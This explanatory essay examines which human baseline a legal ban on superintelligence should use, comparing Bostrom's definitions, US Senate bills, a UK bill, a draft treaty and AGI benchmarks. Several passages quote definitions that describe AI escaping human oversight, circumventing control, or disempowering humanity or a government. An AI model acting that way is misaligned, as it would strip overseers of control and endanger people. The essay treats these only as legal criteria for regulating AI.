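# Choosing the human baseline for a legal definition of superintelligence

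## What is a human baseline, and why does a ban on superintelligence need one?

A human baseline is the human performance against which a law or a test measures an AI system. A ban on superintelligence needs one because superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody can judge whether a system meets that definition without first deciding which humans to compare it with and under what conditions those humans work. Legislators already face this problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the US Congress in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

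An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Examiners give an AI system 100 tasks from every kind of desk work, such as drafting a contract, finding the fault in a program or reading a medical scan. The system completes 70. The median adult, ranked by score, completes 20. The examiners also give each task to the best living specialist in it, working alone, and these specialists complete 80 in total. A team of five professionals from different fields completes 70.

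Whether a ban on superintelligence covers an AI system can depend on which humans the system is compared with. Suppose a legislature bans AI that "outperforms humans", and a developer sells a system that outperforms the median adult, performs about as well as a team of professionals, and falls short of the best human experts. If a court takes "humans" to mean the median adult, the system is plainly illegal. The developer could go on selling it if the law instead said "outperforms the best human experts". If the law said "outperforms a team of professionals", lawyers would argue over whether the ban applied.

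The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds to the difficulty. It usually means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work, which puts it a step below superintelligence, but people use the term loosely. The AI company OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The legal scholar Noam Kolt quotes this description in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) and defines superintelligence as AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". The two definitions are hard to tell apart, so a legislature that borrowed Kolt's wording for a ban would probably forbid what OpenAI calls AGI, even if it meant to ban only superintelligence.

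### Bostrom's two baselines

The best-known definitions of superintelligence come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and they use different human baselines. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book describes one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, according to the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book). *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists both as definitions of the same term.

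"The best human brains" and "humans" are different baselines. The system in the example beats the median adult by 50 tasks but falls 10 short of the best specialists, so it might count as superintelligent under the 2014 wording ("humans") but could not under the 1998 wording ("the best human brains"). "Humans" is also unclear, since it can mean the typical person, every person, or humanity as a whole, including what people achieve together.

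Bostrom probably did not mean to lower the standard. Elsewhere in the 2014 book he required a superintelligence to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in a wide range of broad mental fields. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted this definition in a lecture at Gresham College and added that Bostrom himself conceded it was vague. The difference hardly mattered for Bostrom's purposes, because he was thinking about machines far beyond any person, whether the best physicist or the median adult. It matters for a statute, which has to deal with systems that are still improving and can spend years above the median adult but below the best specialist.

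In 1998, Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. He argued that they can do tasks no individual could, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. By 2014, he had accepted a collective form of superintelligence. Neither position settles whether a legal definition may use a company as the human baseline. This matters because an AI system could outperform every living individual but not a large firm.

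### The choices inside every definition

Anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with people has to make the same few choices. If a drafter leaves one unstated, a court will in effect decide it.

A drafter first has to choose the *reference population*, the group from which the baseline is drawn, such as all adults or practising specialists. The drafter then picks a level of performance within that group. A *median-human baseline* is the performance of the person in the middle of the group, so the median practising radiologist and the median adult give very different baselines for reading a scan. A *top-expert baseline* is the performance of the best individual human at each task. No one person performs that well on every task. In the example, the 80 tasks are the work of many specialists, and the most gifted single human might complete 45 of the 100.

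A human baseline also depends on the number of people. A *collective baseline* is the performance of people working together, from a small team up to all of humanity. In the example, five professionals completed 70 tasks, and a firm with a thousand staff might complete 95.

The tools people may use matter as much as the numbers. Here, an *unaided human* works without AI but may still use a calculator, a law library or a search engine, so a drafter who writes "unaided" still has to list which tools are allowed. An *AI-assisted human* works with AI tools. If a chatbot raises the median adult's score from 20 tasks to 60, the system's lead shrinks from 50 tasks to 10.

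The date determines whether the baseline can shift after the law passes. A *fixed-date baseline* is human performance on a date named in the law, with the tools available then. A *moving baseline* is human performance when the law is applied. If the system stays at 70 while the median adult, with the tools of 2036, reaches 75, the ban no longer covers the system under a moving baseline, although the system hasn't changed, but still covers it under a fixed-date baseline. Bostrom's phrase "the best current human minds" would be awkward in a statute because "current" could refer to the day of enactment or the day of the trial.

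A human baseline should also specify how long the specialists have for each task and whether they can pay for help. One definition in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes human-level AI that can reproduce a human "at any cost and speed" from human-level AI that is as cheap as the human it replaces. A system that needs a million dollars of computing to match a day of a lawyer's work would meet only the first standard.

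The last element is the *margin*, which is how far an AI system must exceed the baseline before the law applies. Published definitions differ most on this element. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* records a definition of "superhuman general-purpose AI" that requires only that systems be "as good or better than humans across nearly all tasks", which sets no margin. Another describes superintelligence as AI that might be as far above people as people are above insects. Words like "much" and "greatly" fall somewhere between these and have no unit. The system in the example completes three and a half times as many tasks as the median adult, but it is unclear whether that counts as "greatly" more. The test can also cap the margin. The specialists complete 80 of the 100 tasks, so even a perfect system could not beat them by more than a quarter.

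The table sorts the definitions quoted so far by the choices that their authors made.

| Definition | People in the comparison | Margin | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | "the best human brains" | "much smarter" | unstated |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, page 22 | "humans" | "greatly exceeds" | unstated |
| Bostrom's 2014 book, later wording | "the best current human minds" | "greatly outperform" | "current" |
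| Kolt, 2026 | "humans" | none | unstated |
| OpenAI, for AGI | "humans" | none | unstated |

None of these wordings mentions tools, time or money, or makes clear whether the people work alone or together. These omissions matter little in a philosophical essay or a company's mission statement, but in a criminal statute they would leave a developer unable to tell in advance whether a project was lawful.

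### Too low and too high

A baseline that is too low makes a ban overinclusive, meaning that it covers systems already on sale that the legislature did not want to forbid. With a median-adult baseline and no margin, the ban in the example would cover both the system that completed 70 tasks and a much weaker one that completed 21. A baseline that is too high makes the ban underinclusive, so it applies only after the danger has arrived. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria appear in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, holds that a legal definition of AI should avoid both faults and should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

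Whether a threshold for superintelligence is too high depends on what people fear. Many supporters of a ban fear losing control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Wang was not proposing a legal threshold, but a ban that used his margin would be useless if people lose control to a system only twice as capable as humans. A ban can also fail by requiring too much breadth. A system might surpass every human at breaking into computers or designing better AI but remain poor at much else, and a ban that applies only to systems superior at nearly all cognitive work would not cover it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* makes a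 related point about definitions based on general ability: dangerous capabilities may emerge in systems that are not yet fully general.

Older laws have gone wrong in both directions. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The controls became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they held back American manufacturers. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The review calls such cases "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a stand-in for the thing that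 worries them and the stand-in fails to match it.

The computer case is an imperfect guide to a ban on superintelligence. Ordinary computers became fast enough to cross the export threshold, and officials rightly concluded that the threshold was out of date. A superintelligence ban is meant to take effect when AI systems reach its threshold. If they reach it and nothing dangerous has happened, there will be heavy pressure to raise it, and it will be hard to tell whether the threshold was too low or the warning was timely. Export officials could also calculate the quantity they regulated from a machine's specifications, whereas a human baseline depends on who took the test.

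There is a case for setting the baseline too low rather than too high. A legislature can amend a ban that covers too much, as American officials kept amending the export threshold, but if a ban takes effect after people have lost control of a system, amending it won't restore that control. However, if a ban outlawed software in daily use, legislators might repeal it and leave no legal limit at all. The law professor Ryan Calo found that American rules for drones and self-driving cars in the early 2010s were either too broad or too narrow, and that legislators repealed some of them. So a lower baseline makes sense only until the ban begins to cover tools that people rely on.

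A legislature could try to avoid this problem by measuring something other than human performance. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses thresholds of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Compute is far easier to measure than ability, but as developers learn to use it more efficiently, the same amount produces a more capable system. A compute limit may be a good way to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but a court would still need a separate definition of superintelligence.

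### Why the bare word will not do

If Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it, the meaning would be left to others. American courts often give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists mean by it. Congress also can't count on agencies to fill the gap as it once did. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened agencies' authority to interpret the statutes they administer, so more now depends on the text Congress enacts. They warn that a few words can substantially change a law's reach.

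The ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" has been in doubt since the autumn of 2026. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reported. A week later he signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, Giella writes, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition contains no human baseline, and even a spam filter meets it.

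The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which produces much of the federal government's technical guidance on AI, has adopted the change. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is its old topic page on artificial intelligence with a new title, and was last edited the day after Trump signed the order. The page still lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

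The order applies only to non-statutory documents of the executive branch, and the lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to do the same, except for frontier models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

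A court applying a ban that left "superintelligence" undefined would therefore find two meanings in official use. Under the White House's meaning, the ban would cover nearly all AI software, including spam filters. Under Lieu's, it would cover only systems near a high bar, and the court would still have to decide which humans set that bar and how far above them a system must be.

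## Which human baselines do the proposed bans use?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, campaigners, legislators and researchers published five texts that call for a ban on superintelligence or define it for a law. None has legal force. A petition and two US Senate bills compare an AI system's performance with that of people. A British bill and a draft treaty define superintelligence by what a system could overpower, such as a state or all of humanity.

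### Definitions that compare performance

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a petition called the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to the preamble, AI companies are trying to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

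"All humans" rules out a median-human baseline, since a system that beats only the typical person does not outperform everyone. The phrase could still mean all humans taken one at a time or all humans working together. On the first reading, the system has to beat the best individual at each task, which is a top-expert baseline. On the second, the baseline is collective and far higher. Suppose the system in the earlier example improves to complete 90 of the 100 tasks. It now beats the best living specialists working alone, who complete 80, but not the firm with a thousand staff, which completes 95. Leaving aside the word "significantly", a ban would cover this system on the first reading but not the second. A petition can leave the choice between readings open because it carries no criminal penalties.

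The older of the two Senate bills would not ban superintelligence either. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers who stayed out of the programme would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027.

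S. 2938 defines a superintelligence as an AI that has three characteristics, or could easily be modified to have them. It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't define "human", which could refer to a typical person, an expert or a team. It defines the machine more carefully. The definition covers AI that can "enable a device or software" to reach human performance, so a developer could not escape it because the model needs other software. It also covers AI that can easily be modified to qualify, which addresses developers who leave the last step to the customer. The bill gives no similar guidance on whether the human may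 use a search engine, consult a colleague or take an extra week.

The gap does little harm in this bill, because a developer's duties depend on the amount of computing and not on the comparison with humans. The definition matters mainly for the advice Congress would receive. Officials would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and draw up options, possibly including nationalisation, in case one seemed likely to. If they compared AI with the wrong humans, their report would mislead Congress.

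Sanders and Casar use nearly the same wording as S. 2938 for a much harsher measure, a ban on superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September 2026, which made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call outright for a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording is so close that the sponsors probably started from S. 2938.

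But the summary leaves out the other two characteristics. A system that equals people at most work but needs close direction throughout is not a superintelligence under S. 2938, though it is under the summary, and its builders could then face up to 20 years in prison. The summary's definition depends much more on the word "human", which is no clearer than before. It is also looser about breadth, since "a broad range" of tasks might mean 30 of the 100 in the example, whereas "most" means at least 51.

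The summary has an alternative test, which a system can meet whatever its general level of performance. This test covers AI capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. It would cover the narrow but dangerous hacking system that a comparison across many fields would miss. How much else it adds depends on the human baseline in the first test. If a system needs only to match a typical person across a broad range of tasks, the first test already covers nearly every general-purpose system that could disempower anyone.

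The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September as S. 5493. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause work on systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. It would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. These traits need no human baseline. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Republican-controlled Congress. Del Schlangen, a critic of the ban, reports in Reason that Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would deal only with AI that designs better AI.

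### "Match" or "exceed"

Journalists described the introduced bill with different verbs from the one in the sponsors' summary. The Associated Press, which received the bill first, reported that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", in a story Fortune ran as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Roll Call also wrote "exceeds". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described a system that "beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks".

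These reports do not prove that Sanders and Casar dropped the word "match", because reporters may have shortened the phrase themselves. Even the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on the day of the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the ban as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence", although the summary it linked to had "match or exceed".

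Stan's version supports both possibilities. It has "most domains or tasks" where the summary had "a broad range", so the sponsors probably revised the definition before they introduced the bill. But "most domains or tasks" is Hawley and Blumenthal's phrase, and their clause begins "match or exceed", so the sponsors may have moved closer to the older text and kept its verbs. The press reports therefore leave the verb in S. 5493 uncertain, and a developer would have to check the definition in the bill before relying on either version.

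A ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance forbids AGI as well as superintelligence. If the ban said only "exceed", a developer could lawfully build a system exactly as good as people. Developers may already be close to building one. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported.

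In a simple count of tasks, though, "match" and "exceed" set almost the same threshold. The median adult in the example completes 20 tasks, so a system matches that adult at 20 and exceeds the adult at 21. No examiner could reliably tell the two systems apart with a 100-task test. The choice of humans moves the threshold much further, since a system must complete 80 tasks to match the best specialists. A ban on systems that exceed the median adult would therefore be far stricter than a ban on systems that match the best specialists, even though "exceed" sounds more demanding.

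The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters more where people already do a task perfectly. If competent bookkeepers add up a ledger without mistakes, an AI system can match them but cannot exceed them, unless the law also counts speed or cost. Suppose 55 of the 100 tasks are like this. No system could then exceed human performance on most of the tasks, so a ban that used only "exceed" would never apply, while a ban that used "match" could count all 55.

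If the humans in the comparison may use AI, including the system being tested, they can submit the system's answers and do at least as well as it does. At best the system could then match human performance, so its developer would have a complete defence against a ban on systems that "exceed" it. A drafter who chooses "exceed" therefore has to say which tools the humans may use.

"Match" leaves unclear how close a system must come to the human baseline. If a system completes 19 tasks and the median adult completes 20, its developer would deny that it matches, and a prosecutor would answer that the difference is within the test's margin of error. "Exceed" does not specify a margin either, so it covers a system that is only slightly better than people, which nobody would ordinarily call a superintelligence.

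### Definitions based on what a system could overpower

The British bill avoids these problems because it defines superintelligence without comparing cognitive performance. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

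ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the "relevant human authorities" as they carry out their work. The draft lists these authorities as the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and police forces. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, quotes the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced, except that it has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

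Sobel took a similar approach in an earlier amendment, published as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This set a higher bar in one respect, because a system had to threaten international stability as well as a single country's security. It also didn't specify whose oversight the system had to escape, whereas the bill lists the authorities.

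The list makes the bill's baseline collective, since all four authorities are organisations. It also makes breadth irrelevant. A system that could cripple the intelligence services would count even if it wrote poor essays and could not read a medical scan. The list does not settle whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one, and "police forces" could mean every force in the country or a couple of small ones. The "circumvent" condition is also easy to meet, since ordinary criminals often circumvent the police. In practice, the requirement of serious damage to national security would have to separate a superintelligence from a good tool for fraud. The definition also does not specify what the authorities may use to defend themselves, although the result might depend on whether the intelligence services had their own AI.

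A prosecutor would not always have to prove that a system met this definition. The draft makes it an offence to work intentionally towards a superintelligence, or with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Work designed to produce a material improvement in certain skills, including cyberattack and the manipulation of people, counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence. A court would judge recklessness by what a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done. An improvement is material if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful. The draft applies these human standards to the developer's conduct and the interpretation of test results, and neither requires comparing the system's abilities with a human's.

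Under Sobel's bill, an individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. The government will not support the bill but is considering narrower measures against threats to national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

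*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the human baseline that is hardest for an AI to beat among the proposed bans. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to reduce its dangers. It has no official standing.

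Their paper contains two definitions. The introduction describes superintelligence as "AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Read literally, this would exempt a system that was worse than people at a single task. The draft agreement has a more practical test, which covers AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This specifies how far above human level a system must be, which words like "greatly" do not. However, it doesn't specify the conditions under which the system would have to succeed, such as whether humanity has had any warning and whether it can defend itself with AI.

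Sobel's British bill would cover much less capable systems than the MIRI agreement. A system that could paralyse Britain's police and intelligence services, but could not threaten humanity's survival, would be a superintelligence under the bill but not under the agreement. The alternative test in the Sanders–Casar summary falls somewhere between the two. It concerns the disempowerment of humanity, which people could survive, and its example is undermining one government. An American court would have to decide whether undermining that government was enough by itself or was only one way of disempowering humanity.

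### The choices that nobody has made

The table sets out what each text contains. For S. 5493, it combines the sponsors' summary with press reports of the introduced bill.

| Text | Humans named | Tools | Date | Margin | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "all humans" | unstated | unstated | "significantly" | none |
| S. 2938, 2025 | "human" performance | unstated | unstated | none; matching is enough | none; two further traits also required |
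| S. 5493, 2026 | "human" performance | none reported | none reported | none; "match" or "exceed" uncertain | could destroy or disempower humanity |
| UK bill, 2026 | armed forces, Government, intelligence services, police | unstated | unstated | enough to cause serious damage to national security | none; this is the only test |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | humanity | unstated | unstated | enough to destroy humanity | none; this is the only test |

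The columns for tools and dates are empty because no drafter has specified whether the people in the comparison may use AI, or whether their abilities are measured as of the law's passage or the trial. If people may use AI and their abilities are measured as of the trial, human performance rises with every new model, and so does the threshold for the ban.

The texts that compare performance also leave out how long people have for a task, how much they may spend and who decides which tasks count. The choice of tasks could decide a case under S. 2938, which refers to "most domains or tasks". If 60 of an examiner's 100 tasks involve programming, a system that matches people only at programming does so on most tasks but in just one domain. The word "or" suggests that this would be enough to meet the definition. If only 40 of the tasks involved programming, the same system would fall outside it.

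## Does "human" in a statute mean the median human?

If a statute refers to "human cognitive performance" without saying which humans it means, a court would probably take it to mean the performance of a typical person. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning. In ordinary speech, "human" usually refers to what is normal for people. For example, most people would take a statue "taller than a human" to be taller than about 1.7 metres, not taller than Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres. Judges are also reluctant to add words that a legislature left out, and a legislature that wanted a higher standard could have written "the best human experts".

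A developer's lawyer could reply that when people say cheetahs run faster than humans, they mean faster than every human, including Olympic sprinters. "Exceed human performance" can likewise mean exceeding what any person can do. The word "capabilities", which S. 2938 puts beside "performance", strengthens that reading, because a feat "beyond human capabilities" is one that nobody can manage.

The word "superintelligence" would also help the developer. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that defined "chemical weapon" broadly enough to cover almost any toxic chemical. Prosecutors had used it against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door knob and car. The Court refused to read the definition that broadly, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she did using a chemical weapon. Similarly, nobody would ordinarily call a system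 that equals the median adult a superintelligence. Axios reported that Sanders described the target of his ban as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", though judges disagree about how much a sponsor's statements should count. A defendant who faces prison can also ask the court to resolve doubts about the statute's meaning in their favor.

These arguments are strongest where the ban covers only systems that "exceed" human performance. If it covers systems that "match or exceed" it, "human" still more likely means the typical person, because people say a machine matches human performance when it does a job about as well as a person would.

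### Typical of which people?

A court that settles on the typical person still has to choose the reference population, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose a system translates 100 passages from Finnish into English and examiners accept 60 of its translations. The median American adult reads no Finnish and would have none accepted, while the median professional translator of Finnish would have 85 accepted. The system far exceeds human performance if the population is all American adults, but falls well short if it is professional translators. Even a crude program that translated one passage acceptably would exceed the all-adults baseline.

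The best-known scale of AI ability, "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), avoids this result. It ranks a system by the percentage of people it outperforms, and for the middle levels it counts only "adults who possess the relevant skill". Examiners would compare a system's written English, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | A general system at this level |
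|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | Artificial superintelligence |

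A general system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, but it may do much better or worse on the rest. The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but below 100%.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, a post from early 2026, Todd defends using skilled adults as the baseline. He argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire randomly selected people for most jobs. That is a good reason for anyone who wants to know how AI will affect employment. It carries less weight with a legislature worried about losing control of AI, because the legislature cares whether people can stop a system.

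The skilled-adult rule also leaves open who counts as skilled. A student two years into a Finnish course has some skill at translating Finnish. If the reference population includes everyone who can read both languages, the median might be 50 passages, and the system with 60 would pass. If it includes only professionals, the system would fail. The standard also rises as a skill becomes rarer. Nearly every adult can add up a shopping bill, so the median skilled adult at that task is an ordinary person, but the median person among those who can prove new theorems in number theory is a research mathematician.

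*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, proposes comparing AI with a different population, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The tests cover ten broad mental faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, rather than trades such as translation. Everyone has some attention and memory, so there is no special group of practitioners to compare a system with. But a statute that refers to human performance across "domains or tasks" could mean either faculties or trades. The natural comparison is with adults in general if the domain is reasoning, but with translators if it is translation.

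A median has a practical advantage in court because examiners can estimate it from a sample. With 400 randomly chosen adults, the middle score would very probably fall between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the population. Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is much harder to quantify.

### The people implied by "economically valuable work"

Context can settle the reference population even when a definition doesn't name it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", and the word "work" makes readers think of the people who already do it. Todd takes the definition to mean that an employer would prefer the AI to a human for almost any job. Morris and colleagues match it to level 4, which requires a system to equal the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Hardly anyone reads "humans" here as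 the median adult, which would make the standard modest, because the median adult cannot fly an airliner, audit a bank or fill a tooth.

A court could reason the same way about a ban. "Human performance" at reading a medical scan would then mean a radiologist's performance, even though the statute never mentions radiologists. So ordinary meaning points fairly clearly to typical performance, but it is a much weaker guide to which population to use.

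OpenAI's wording has other problems as a legal test. Morris and colleagues observe that a definition based on economic value seems to require that the system be put to work, which legal or social obstacles might prevent for years. A ban using such a definition might apply only once the system was in general use, which is too late for a law meant to stop anyone from building it. The definition has also been hard to use in business. OpenAI said in 2019 that a $1 billion investment from Microsoft would support building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The two companies have since reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions too. In 2026 OpenAI published new principles that put less weight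 on AGI than the charter did, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The well-educated adult

The iPhone comparison comes from *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted a definition that examiners could score. The paper defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

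The paper divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Each domain contains narrower abilities with their own tests. For long-term memory, an examiner might ask the system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. For reasoning, the tests include puzzles in which the system must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

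OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had what researchers call a "jagged" profile. It received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge, 4 for visual processing and 3 for speed. It received none for storing long-term memories, because it kept nothing from one session to the next.

The well-educated adult is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in all ten domains they test, and that a college degree would not be enough. They meant to describe one capable person rather than the pooled knowledge of all educated people, but few graduates have mastered every domain. Burnell and colleagues also criticize existing AGI benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

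A court would struggle with the scoring too. The paper describes tasks and gives examples, but leaves graders to judge whether a system has solved them. Different graders can therefore reach different totals, and each side at a trial would hire its own. With equal weights, which the paper acknowledges are a choice, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which would be a serious disability in a person. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so a severe weakness in one should not be hidden by an average. Under a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to zero.

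In August 2026, the web page for *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues) still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer systems have no official score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applied the well-educated-adult standard to the claim that AGI has arrived and found that the systems tested in 2025 fall short, because the standard requires parity across the whole profile. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, put the chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott thought that long-term memory needed a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering could deal with the rest.

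### Nobody is at the median in everything

A system that beats the median person at every task does something very few people can do. The invented scores below illustrate why.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI system | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The system beats the median at all three tasks. None of the three people reaches the median at all three, because each does badly at one. A perfect copy of Ana would match a human in every respect but still fall below the median at task 2. So a system can equal any one of these people and still fail a test that requires median performance at every task.

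The difference grows with more tasks. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that a randomly chosen person is above the median in all ten would be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11 for ten abilities and 1 in 101 for a hundred.

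Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of their human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it matches in memory are not the same people it matches in reasoning. In the table, the system beats two of the three people at every task, yet each person beats it on at least one task.

This makes the required share of tasks at least as important to a drafter as the word "human". Ana reaches the median at two tasks out of three, so a ban on AI that matches the median human at "most" tasks would cover a system only as capable as Ana. A ban on AI that does so at "nearly all" tasks would not cover that system, or many more capable ones.

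The tasks that help a developer argue that its system falls outside the definition would often be easy ones that most adults can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Drafting a patent or reading a scan would be less useful to the developer, because most adults cannot do either, and any system that can beats the median adult. Morris and colleagues say that to show a system is not AGI at a given level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Under a "nearly all" test, the developer's lawyers would collect such tasks.

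### Have current systems already passed the median?

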